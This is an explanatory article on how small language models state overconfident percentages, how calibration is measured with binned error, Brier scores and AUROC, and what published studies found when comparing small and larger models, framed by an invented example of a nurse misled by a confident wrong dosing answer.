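# Overconfidence of small language models at high stated confidence, and the risk in tutoring and medical advice

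## Small language models and the confidence they state

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text, one short piece at a time. Small language models are light enough to run on a phone or laptop, or cheap enough for a company to offer for free. When a user asks a small model how sure it is of an answer, it usually gives a percentage. Small models often state 90% or more, but their answers are wrong far more often than such a high figure implies. Researchers call this overconfidence, and it matters most when people act on the answers, as patients and learners do.

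In an invented example, a nurse on a maternity ward with no internet connection asks an assistant on her phone whether to give a patient the next dose of magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. She enters that the patient is breathing 12 times a minute and asks how sure the model is. The reply is that she should definitely give the dose on schedule, "95% sure". This is wrong because a World Health Organization guideline requires staff to withhold or delay the drug when the breathing rate falls below 16 a minute. Ren (2026) reproduces the guideline passage in *MAM-AI* from the library of an offline assistant for midwives in Zanzibar.

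The 95% in this exchange is the model's stated confidence, the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Researchers also call it verbalized, expressed or self-reported confidence. The nurse received a high-confidence error, which is a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

### What counts as small

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers. A model with more parameters needs more memory. Gemma 4 E4B, an open model from Google with about 4 billion parameters, takes up 3.66 gigabytes in the compressed form that Ren put on an Android phone, which is large for one app but feasible.

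There is no agreed size limit for small language models. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports that some published definitions set an upper limit of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, while others require only that a model run at a practical speed on consumer hardware. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) use a range of 1 to 8 billion in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion because larger models typically need a high-end graphics processor, but notes that "small" is relative and shifts as hardware improves. The limit is already higher in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, where Shen (2026) counts models of up to 14 billion parameters as small and runs all of them, in compressed form, on a single MacBook Air with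 32 gigabytes of memory.

On the widest of these definitions, a small language model has up to about 15 billion parameters. This definition is usable only for open models, whose developers publish the parameter count. For closed families such as the ones behind ChatGPT, whose sizes are not disclosed, the nearest equivalent is the cheapest tier. A cheap closed model may have many more than 15 billion parameters, so a finding about one kind of model does not automatically apply to the other.

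Some models are hard to classify as small or large. In 2026, Apple announced its third generation of foundation models, including two that run on its devices. One has 3 billion parameters and is small by any definition. The other stores 20 billion in the device's flash memory but loads and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. It stores too many parameters to count as small, but it needs about as little computation per answer as the 3-billion-parameter model.

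### Why people use small models

Many people choose a small model because they cannot rely on a connection. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Telecommunication Union estimate that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and adds that living within reach of a mobile network does not guarantee steady access to a remote service. Where a connection exists, the data may cost too much for routine use. A model on the phone needs a connection only for installation, and not even then if someone copies the files over by hand.

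Privacy is another reason. If the model runs on the device or on a hospital's own servers, a question about a patient does not have to be sent to an outside company. This is a real advantage, but people tend to overstate it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy by itself, because the app may keep logs or send usage data to its developer, and someone may gain access to the disk.

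Nobody pays a per-question fee for a small open model running on the user's own device. The provider of a closed model pays for every answer it computes, and a cheaper model lets it serve people who pay nothing. Small models are also faster on the same hardware. According to Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, the smaller of Google's two Gemma 4 models for Android runs three times as fast as the larger. A small model on a phone can still be slower than a large one in a data center. The reviewer in Android Authority's *Google's underrated AI app unlocked 3 amazing on-device AI tools* used Gemma 4 on a flight without internet and found it useful, but "definitely slower" than ChatGPT or Gemini.

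The uses that bear on medicine and teaching fall roughly into these kinds:

- Specialist assistants that work offline. Okenla and colleagues, at the organization HelpMum Africa, built and tested an Android app for maternal health in Nigeria on Gemma 4 E2B, and it takes questions about medicines from pregnant women, caregivers and health workers, although it is not supposed to prescribe or to change anyone's medication.
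- Models that come with the phone. Apple lets outside developers build on its on-device model at no cost per query, and Cult of Mac lists health and education among the fields in which they do so; MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* describes one such app, Activas, in which people converse with the model about their own health data entirely offline.
- The free tier of a large chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives users of the free and low-priced Go plans GPT-5.6 Luna, the "fastest and lowest-cost model" in its family.

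Companies replace the models in this last group quickly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* already names GPT-6 Luna as the model for the same free users. The version number matters less here than the fact that people who do not pay get the cheapest tier. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reports that the company has dropped its limits on text-only questions from free accounts.

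Shen observes that small models run in settings where the largest models cannot, and that these are also the settings where they are weakest. Users there often have less help as well. A nurse without an internet connection cannot put the same question to a stronger model or look up the guideline online, so she relies more on the confidence stated by the model on her phone than she would in a well-equipped hospital.

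### Three signals of confidence

A model's confidence might show in places other than the number it states. The reply to the nurse also contained the word "definitely", and the model had assigned its answer a probability that she never saw.

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write the next token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, usually from among the most probable. Suppose a nurse asks a multiple-choice question, with A for "give the dose" and B for "withhold it". The model might compute 0.58 for A and 0.40 for B, with the remainder spread over other tokens, and print A. The 0.58 is the token probability of the answer, which the nurse doesn't see. A reply of several sentences contains many tokens, so researchers combine their probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation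 and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a kind of average over all the tokens in the response, so that a long answer does not look doubtful merely because it is long.

When asked to state its confidence, a model generates the digits just as it generates any other text. Researchers may ask for the number along with the answer, as Shen does with a fixed format of one letter and one whole number, or in a second step, as Karmakar and Chatterjee do. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats a printed probability as a separate channel from the probabilities inside the model. The two need not agree. In the multiple-choice version of the nurse's question, a model could compute a probability of 0.58 for its answer and then print "95%". Those digits have token probabilities too, but these measure only how likely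 "95" was as the next piece of text.

Models can also express confidence in words, such as "definitely", "probably", "perhaps" and "I am not very sure", which are harder to score than a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such expressions do not correspond directly to probabilities, so they must first be converted into numbers. A researcher can assign a value to each phrase by hand, such as 0.3 for "I am not very sure", or have a second language model read the reply and estimate how confident it sounds. Either way, the score depends partly on the judgment of the researcher or the second model.

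A user can see the wording of every reply, and a stated number if the app shows one or she asks for it. Users normally cannot see the token probability. A developer who runs an open model on her own computer can read it, but a chat window does not display it, and Shen notes that software built on top of a model often cannot obtain it either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes verbalized confidence from token confidence. The distinction matters because a claim that a model "knows when it is unsure" may be based on token confidence, which patients and students normally do not see.

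Shen calls stated confidence the only confidence signal that a bare text interface offers. That is fair if one wants a number that a program can compare with a threshold, but otherwise a little too strong, since hedging words also signal confidence.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

The quality of a model's stated confidence depends on three separate properties, and a model can have any of them without the others.

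Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of stated confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, and six in ten of those it gives at 60%. It is still wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95%, so showing that the model was miscalibrated would take a large set of answers, not just the nurse's bad one.

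Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, though it could make calibration much better or worse.

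Three imaginary models, each answering the same ten questions, show how far the properties can come apart.

| Model | Right answers out of ten | Stated confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 60% on every answer | −30 points | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 50% on every answer | 0 points | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 99% on the right answers, 95% on the wrong ones | +47 points | 1 |

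Model A is accurate, but its stated confidence is much too low. It is also the same for every answer, so it doesn't help identify the wrong one (a tie counts as half, hence the 0.5). Model B is calibrated because it states 50% confidence in every answer and half of its answers are right, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which half.

Model C is unusual in that its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. An engineer who knew the pattern could set a cut-off at 97% and catch every error, but a nurse or student who sees "95% sure" can't know that on this model it marks a wrong answer. Calibration matters more to the nurse or student, who takes the number at face value, while discrimination matters more to the engineer. Shen makes a related point that methods for correcting a model's confidence after the fact supply "semantics, not discrimination". They can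 make answers given with 90% confidence correct 90% of the time, but they don't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Why the top bin matters most

Researchers check calibration by sorting answers into confidence bins, each covering a range of stated confidence, such as 80 to 90%. The top bin covers 90 to 100% unless a study sets another limit, and any wrong answer in it is a high-confidence error.

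When an error falls outside the top bin, the lower stated confidence at least warns the user. Had the phone shown "55% sure", the nurse would have had a reason to consult a colleague or the printed guideline before giving the drug, whereas 95% gives her a reason to go ahead. Anyone with limited time to check will sensibly start with the doubtful answers, and so will check those in the top bin last or not at all.

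The system Shen studies compares the model's confidence in each answer with a threshold. It sends out answers at or above the threshold without human review and passes the rest to a person, a step known as deferral. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the model produces a hundred answers at 95% confidence. If the model is calibrated, about five of them are wrong, which the operator may have decided to accept. If only 70 are right, 30 wrong answers go out without review. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% would not have helped, because all hundred answers are above both.

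## Measuring calibration across confidence bins

An operator who sets a 90% confidence threshold cannot tell from the stated confidence alone whether 95% or only 70% of the answers above it are right. To find out, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, have it state its confidence in each answer, and count how often it is right. Some choices in this procedure can change the result considerably.

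### Asking for an answer and a number

Most studies use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 200 such questions to 15 closed models. They ask for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explain that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Karmakar and Chatterjee ask for a decimal between 0 and 1 in a follow-up question.

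A program called a parser then finds the number in the reply. This is easy if the reply is "0.8" and harder if it is "fairly sure, maybe 85 to 90". Karmakar and Chatterjee's parser accepts percentages, decimals and phrases such as "80 out of 100", and rejects replies with several values. Shen uses a strict parser first, then a more lenient one on replies that fail. This made a large difference for Llama 3.2 1B, because only 27.7% of its replies fitted the requested format but 71.6% contained a usable confidence.

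Some replies contain no usable number or no answer at all. Leaving them out can make a model look better than it is, because it may fail to give a usable reply most often on the hardest questions, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues score each one as a random guess at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano, one of the smaller models they tested, gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. Most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, which models often declined to quote for copyright reasons.

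### Sorting answers into bins

After extracting the numbers, researchers sort the answers into confidence bins and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. They often use ten bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on).

Suppose a small model and a large model answer the same 1,000 questions. Each states 75% confidence on 50 answers, 85% on 150 and 95% on 800.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Small model: right | Small model: accuracy | Large model: right | Large model: accuracy |
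|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 35 | 70% |
| 85% | 150 | 90 | 60% | 120 | 80% |
| 95% | 800 | 520 | 65% | 744 | 93% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 635 | 63.5% | 899 | 89.9% |

A user who saw only the stated confidences could not tell these models apart. In the top confidence bin, however, the small model makes 280 errors and the large one makes 56, while a perfectly calibrated model would make 40.

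*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) expresses this kind of gap as a bet. Someone who believes a 95% figure should be willing to risk $19 to win $1, because that bet breaks even when 19 of 20 answers are right. In the small model's top bin, the bettor would win $1 on 65 of every 100 answers and lose $19 on the other 35, an average loss of $6 per answer. In the large model's top bin, the average loss would be 40 cents.

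### Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point or bar for each bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

The large model's three points would lie just under the diagonal. The small model's would lie far below it and rise more slowly, since accuracy increases by only 15 percentage points while stated confidence increases by 20.

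An ordinary reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. The small model's point at 75% is based on 50 answers and its point at 95% on 800, but the two look equally reliable. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave out bins with fewer than five answers, which removes the least reliable points, but a point based on six answers is hardly more reliable.

### Expected calibration error and the overconfidence gap

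Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with more weight for bins that contain more answers:

ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of answers, n(b) is the number in bin b, acc(b) is their accuracy and conf(b) is their mean confidence. The sum runs over all the bins. For the two models this gives:

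Small model: 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.29

Large model: 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.026

The overconfidence gap is simpler and needs no bins. It is mean confidence minus accuracy:

Overconfidence gap = (1/N) × Σ [c(i) − y(i)]

Here c(i) is the stated confidence in answer i, as a fraction, and y(i) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Both models have a mean confidence of 92.5%, so the gap is 92.5 − 63.5 = 29 points for the small model and 92.5 − 89.9 = 2.6 points for the large model.

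These figures equal the ECEs because both models are overconfident in every bin. When a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the errors cancel in the gap but not in ECE. A model that states 95% confidence on half its answers and 55% on the rest, and is right on 75% of each half, has a gap of zero and an ECE of 0.20. Shen proves that ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap.

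ECE has no sign, so a severely underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.29. Researchers who care about the direction also report a signed measure, but their sign conventions differ. In *Confidence Bench*, a positive value means overconfidence, as in the formula above. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, proposed a measure of direction called Net Calibration Error, and *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading, reports a value of +0.063 for GPT Nano as *under*confidence.

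### The Brier score

The Brier score also needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ [c(i) − y(i)]²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, 361 times as much. In the small model's top bin, 520 right answers and 280 wrong ones add up to 254.0. The 85% bin adds 45.4 and the 75% bin adds 15.6, for a total of 315. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a Brier score of 0.315. The large model's sum is 52.4 + 24.4 + 10.6 = 87.4, so its score is 0.087.

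About four fifths of the small model's score comes from its high-confidence errors. A model that stated 50% on every answer would score 0.25 no matter how many it got right, so the small model's stated confidence is worse by this measure than no information.

The squaring also has a theoretical justification. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected score is:

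(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The stated confidence c does not affect q(1 − q), and (c − q)² is smallest when c equals q. A model therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure because it has this property.

The drawback of the Brier score is that it mixes accuracy with calibration, because its q(1 − q) term depends on accuracy. In *Confidence Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score (0.103), but Gemini was right more often (82.7% against 76.0%) and Claude had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086).

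### AUROC

Unlike these measures, AUROC isolates discrimination. To calculate it, researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average score over all pairs.

The small model has 635 right answers and 365 wrong ones, which makes 231,775 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 46,450 pairs, and 151,625 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the model's AUROC is (46,450 + 75,812.5) / 231,775 = 0.53, barely better than chance. The large model has 899 × 101 = 90,799 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35,280 of them and 45,789 are ties, so its AUROC is 0.64.

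Even 0.64 is modest. The top bin contains 56 of the large model's 101 errors, so someone who checked only the answers below 90% would miss most of them. The many ties lower both models' scores, and ties are unavoidable when a model states 95% on 800 of 1,000 answers.

### When a low ECE misleads

The easiest way for a model to get a perfect ECE is to state its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the small model stated 63.5% on all 1,000 answers, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC exactly 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same trick for classifiers and calls it "absurd", since the stated confidence no longer distinguishes one answer from another. The trick would also improve the small model's Brier score from 0.315 to 0.232, because correcting its average confidence lowers the score far more than losing its little discrimination raises it.

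Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with a reward that penalized miscalibrated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model still stated only a few different confidence values, and training mostly changed how often it used each one.

A model that is nearly always right can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* attributes the ECE of one small Gemini model to near-maximum confidence on every decision. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B answered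 89.2% of a set of science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was only 0.509, where 0.5 is chance.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters that accepts images, on identifying the food in a photograph from four options. On clear photographs, it was right 99% of the time and stated about 90% confidence, so it looked reasonably calibrated, if slightly underconfident. On very dark versions of the same photographs, which made the task harder, its accuracy fell to 22% but its mean stated confidence was still 87%, and ECE rose to 0.65. Because its confidence hardly changed, the low ECE on clear photographs was due to its high accuracy there.

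ECE is the weighted average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bins, but people also tend to read it as an error rate. An ECE of 0.10 does not mean that one answer in ten is confidently wrong. A model that gives 95% confidence on each of 1,000 answers and gets 850 right has an ECE of 0.10 and makes 150 high-confidence errors. A model that gives 60% confidence on each and gets 700 right has the same ECE but makes no high-confidence errors, because its stated confidence never reaches 90%.

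Averaging over all the bins can also hide severe miscalibration in the top bin. Suppose a model gives 900 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right, and 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 35% are right. Almost two thirds of its most confident answers are wrong, yet its ECE is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, which most readers would consider good. For a patient or student who acts on high-confidence answers, the accuracy of the top bin and the number of answers in it are more informative than ECE.

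### Round numbers, empty bins and small samples

Binned measures work best when confidences spread over the whole scale, but language models' confidences rarely do. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, most of them very large, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Nearly all replies were multiples of five.

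Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at a few high values for both wrong and right answers.

As a result, most bins are empty or nearly so, and ECE depends almost entirely on one or two of them. The placement of the bin edges then matters a great deal. The formula in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* puts a stated confidence of exactly 90% in the 80 to 90% bin, whereas a top bin defined as "90% or more" includes it. Dai and Wang found that Llama 4 Scout stated exactly 90 on 38.9% of its answers. Moving the edge slightly would move all of these answers into or out of the top bin and change the count of high-confidence errors.

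The number of bins also affects ECE. For the same GPT-5.2 answers to one set of questions, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. Over- and underconfidence can cancel inside a wide bin, so splitting every bin in two can raise ECE but never lower it.

One remedy is adaptive binning, in which every bin contains the same number of answers and the edges fall wherever they must. With B bins of N/B answers each, the weights are all equal:

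Adaptive ECE = (1/B) × Σ |acc(b) − conf(b)|

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten equal-count bins to test open models, including the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The type of bin can affect the result, since switching from equal-width to equal-count bins lowered GPT-5.2's ECE in Dai and Wang's data from 0.082 to 0.051.

Equal-count bins avoid empty bins but may have to split answers with the same stated confidence arbitrarily. In the two-model example, eight of the ten 100-answer bins would contain only answers at 95%. The large model's 56 errors at that confidence would average seven per bin. If one bin happened to get only three, it would look underconfident, and its gap would add to ECE instead of canceling against the other bins' overconfidence. The arbitrary split would therefore raise the large model's ECE somewhat above 0.026. The small model's would stay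 at 0.29 because each of its 95% bins would contain far more than the five errors expected at that confidence.

Small samples can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated in any kind of bin. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 95% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero only when exactly 19 are right, which happens about 38% of the time. One more or one fewer right answer creates a gap of five points, and a gap in either direction raises ECE. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, and the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that this bias is worst for well-calibrated models and smaller with equal-count bins. A reported ECE of 0.03 from a few hundred questions may therefore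 be indistinguishable from perfect calibration, but sampling noise cannot plausibly explain an ECE of 0.29 from 1,000 questions.

The accuracy measured in a single bin is also uncertain, especially when the bin has few answers. The small model's 65% accuracy in the top bin is based on 800 answers and has a margin of error of about three points. The large model's 70% accuracy in the lowest bin is based on only 50 answers and has a margin of about 13 points, so the five-point gap in that bin could easily be due to chance.

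AUROC does not use bins, but its precision still depends on the number of errors. On clear photographs, Ferdous reports an AUROC of 0.49 for the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.92 for its token probability, and treats the difference as statistically robust because the intervals do not overlap. However, the model was 99% accurate on about 100 photographs, so it gave roughly one wrong answer. Ferdous obtained the intervals by resampling the same answers, which cannot show how a different error would have ranked. The result under strong glare is better evidence because it includes about 13 errors. The AUROCs there are 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability, although their intervals overlap slightly.

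### Fifteen small models under five prompts

In May 2026, Karmakar and Chatterjee published a study of how much such choices affect conclusions about small models. They tested 15 open models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, but their findings about confidence come from only five, all trained to follow instructions. In five tests, models classified the sentiment of film reviews, judged whether one sentence follows from another, identified the topics of news stories, and answered school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and harder questions with up to ten options each (MMLU-Pro).

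In each test, the models answered the same 500 questions with five different prompts. One was a plain instruction, and another placed the instruction before the question. A third included three worked examples, a fourth asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the last gave no instruction and ended with "The answer is:".

The step-by-step prompt revealed a problem with the marking. The program took the first character of each reply as the answer, but models that reason first tend to begin with a word such as "The" or "Let". As a result, average accuracy on the science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 76% when Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for the final answer, and 81% when they had the models add a single letter at the end. Calibration calculated from the faulty marks would have falsely shown enormous overconfidence.

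Token probability has two common definitions, raw and normalized. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over words that are not valid answers. The raw probability of A is 0.30. The normalized probability, calculated over only the valid letters, is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Papers calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from either version and call both results ECE.

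Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, switching between raw and normalized token probabilities changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in almost a quarter of the combinations. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on film reviews with the reasoning prompt, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones. Stated confidence is unaffected because a stated "95%" needs no normalizing. A researcher could therefore make token probability look much better or much worse than stated confidence by choosing one definition over the other.

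A model asked to state its confidence may not give a readable number. On film reviews, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in 0.2% of its replies after the plain prompt and in 98.8% after the prompt ending in "The answer is:". The request for confidence was the same, and only the wording of the original question differed. With the plain prompt, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share of readable replies from 0.2% to 32.4%. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded every combination in which fewer than 80% of replies had a readable number, because the readable replies might not be typical.

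The clearest overconfidence was on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | +60.0 points | 0.625 | 0.085 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | +60.8 points | 0.608 | 0.192 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | +67.3 points | 0.673 | 0.315 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | +70.7 points | 0.707 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | +78.4 points | 0.783 | 0.497 |

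Gemma 3 4B answered about one question in six correctly and stated a confidence of roughly 94%. For every model except Llama, the ECE of stated confidence is nearly equal to the overconfidence gap, as we would expect if the model is overconfident at every confidence level it states.

The result mostly held when Karmakar and Chatterjee changed the wording to ask for a percentage. All five models were still overconfident, and four of the gaps changed by less than ten points. Llama's fell from 60 points to 32, but that figure comes from a single prompt. Some details are less certain because two of the paper's tables give different values for how much higher the ECE of stated confidence was than that of token probability (for Mistral, 0.582 and 0.490).

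A gap of 60 to 78 points is larger than a user should expect on an ordinary question. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%, and these models did not score far above that. None of the prompts behind the figures let the models reason before answering, which may have lowered their accuracy further. Prompt wording also had a large effect on accuracy in another test, on film reviews. Excluding the prompt that asked for reasoning, the best and worst prompts differed by 50 points for Mistral 7B and by 8 for Phi-4-mini, which is about half its size. Unless stated confidence changes with accuracy, the overconfidence gap changes by the same amount, so a figure from one prompt depends on both the prompt and the model.

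Results on the four easier tests were mixed. Karmakar and Chatterjee subtracted the ECE of token probability from that of stated confidence and found differences from about −0.32 to +0.30. At −0.32, stated confidence was much better calibrated than token probability. A difference near zero could mean that both signals were well calibrated or that both were equally poorly calibrated. Overconfidence was worst when a model was rarely right and its token probability was spread over several options, but it still stated high confidence.

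## Small and large models compared at high stated confidence

Karmakar and Chatterjee measured stated confidence in five models, all with fewer than 8 billion parameters, so their results cannot show whether a larger model's stated confidence would be more reliable. It could be more reliable because the model states a lower number when it is likely to be wrong, or because it keeps stating 95% and is right more often. Only the lower number would let a user see that an answer may be wrong when her question is hard even for the larger model.

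### Eleven models on two question sets

In August 2026, Shen compared eleven open models: five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion, and three Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion. Each model answered 2,288 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 25,168 predictions. Shen used 400 of the questions to fit corrections and calculated the results from the other 1,888. These include 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options repeat common misconceptions.

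In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option originally came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have had a perfect score. A model that merely favored the first option would have looked accurate, and its high confidence would have looked justified. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which reduced the score for always choosing A to 24.8%. Any study that scored the unshuffled version by letter may have understated overconfidence.

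The Qwen2.5 models cover the widest range of sizes. The values below are from before any correction.

| Parameters | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE | Science: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
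| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

ECE on the science questions fell from 0.497 to 0.023. Shen attributes the larger models' better calibration to their higher accuracy, rather than to more hedging or better judgment of their own answers. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both question sets, and accuracy rose toward that level as the models got larger.

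The table allows a rough check of each model's mean confidence, which cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE because ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap. On the science questions, this limit is 83% for the smallest Qwen model and 94% for the largest. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals the limit. The larger models therefore probably hedged less than the smallest one, with slightly higher mean confidence.

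The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered more science questions correctly than the 1.5-billion model (75.0% against 66.5%) but had a slightly higher ECE, most likely because its stated confidence rose even more than its accuracy. Shen's data cover three model families and two question sets, which give sixteen comparisons between a model and the next larger one in its family. The larger model was more accurate in all sixteen and had a lower ECE in all but this one.

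Discrimination improved less, and not in every family. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66, so its confidence carries some information about which answers are wrong. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.54 on the science questions and 0.52 on TruthfulQA, hardly better than the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded prompt. Their median confidence stayed at 90% to 95%, while their accuracy ranged from 27% for the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, to 78% for the largest, Qwen2.5 14B. At least half of Gemma's answers therefore had a stated confidence of 90% or higher. Even if those included all of its right answers, at most 54% of them could be right.

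### How often small models state 95% or more

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, counted how many answers were at the very top of the confidence scale, which a median does not show. The study was preregistered, meaning Cacioli published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions without multiple-choice options. The prompt told them only to answer and then state their confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100.

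Cacioli had predicted that the models would state 95% confidence or more on over 60% of their answers on average. They did so on 91.7% of answers on average, and the individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Across more than 500 answers, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50%. Accuracy was mostly between 59% and 76%.

Cacioli does not report accuracy within the top bin, but these figures set an upper limit on it. If a model states at least 95% confidence on 92% of its answers and gets 76% of all its answers right, at most 83% of the confident answers can be right, even if they include every right answer. At an overall accuracy of 59%, the limit is 64%.

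In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions before trying to retrain it. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions and answered 57.2% of all 1,000 correctly. Between 56% and 59% of its near-certain answers were therefore right, depending on how it did on the rest. A user who took its stated confidence at face value would have expected at least 95% of those answers to be right.

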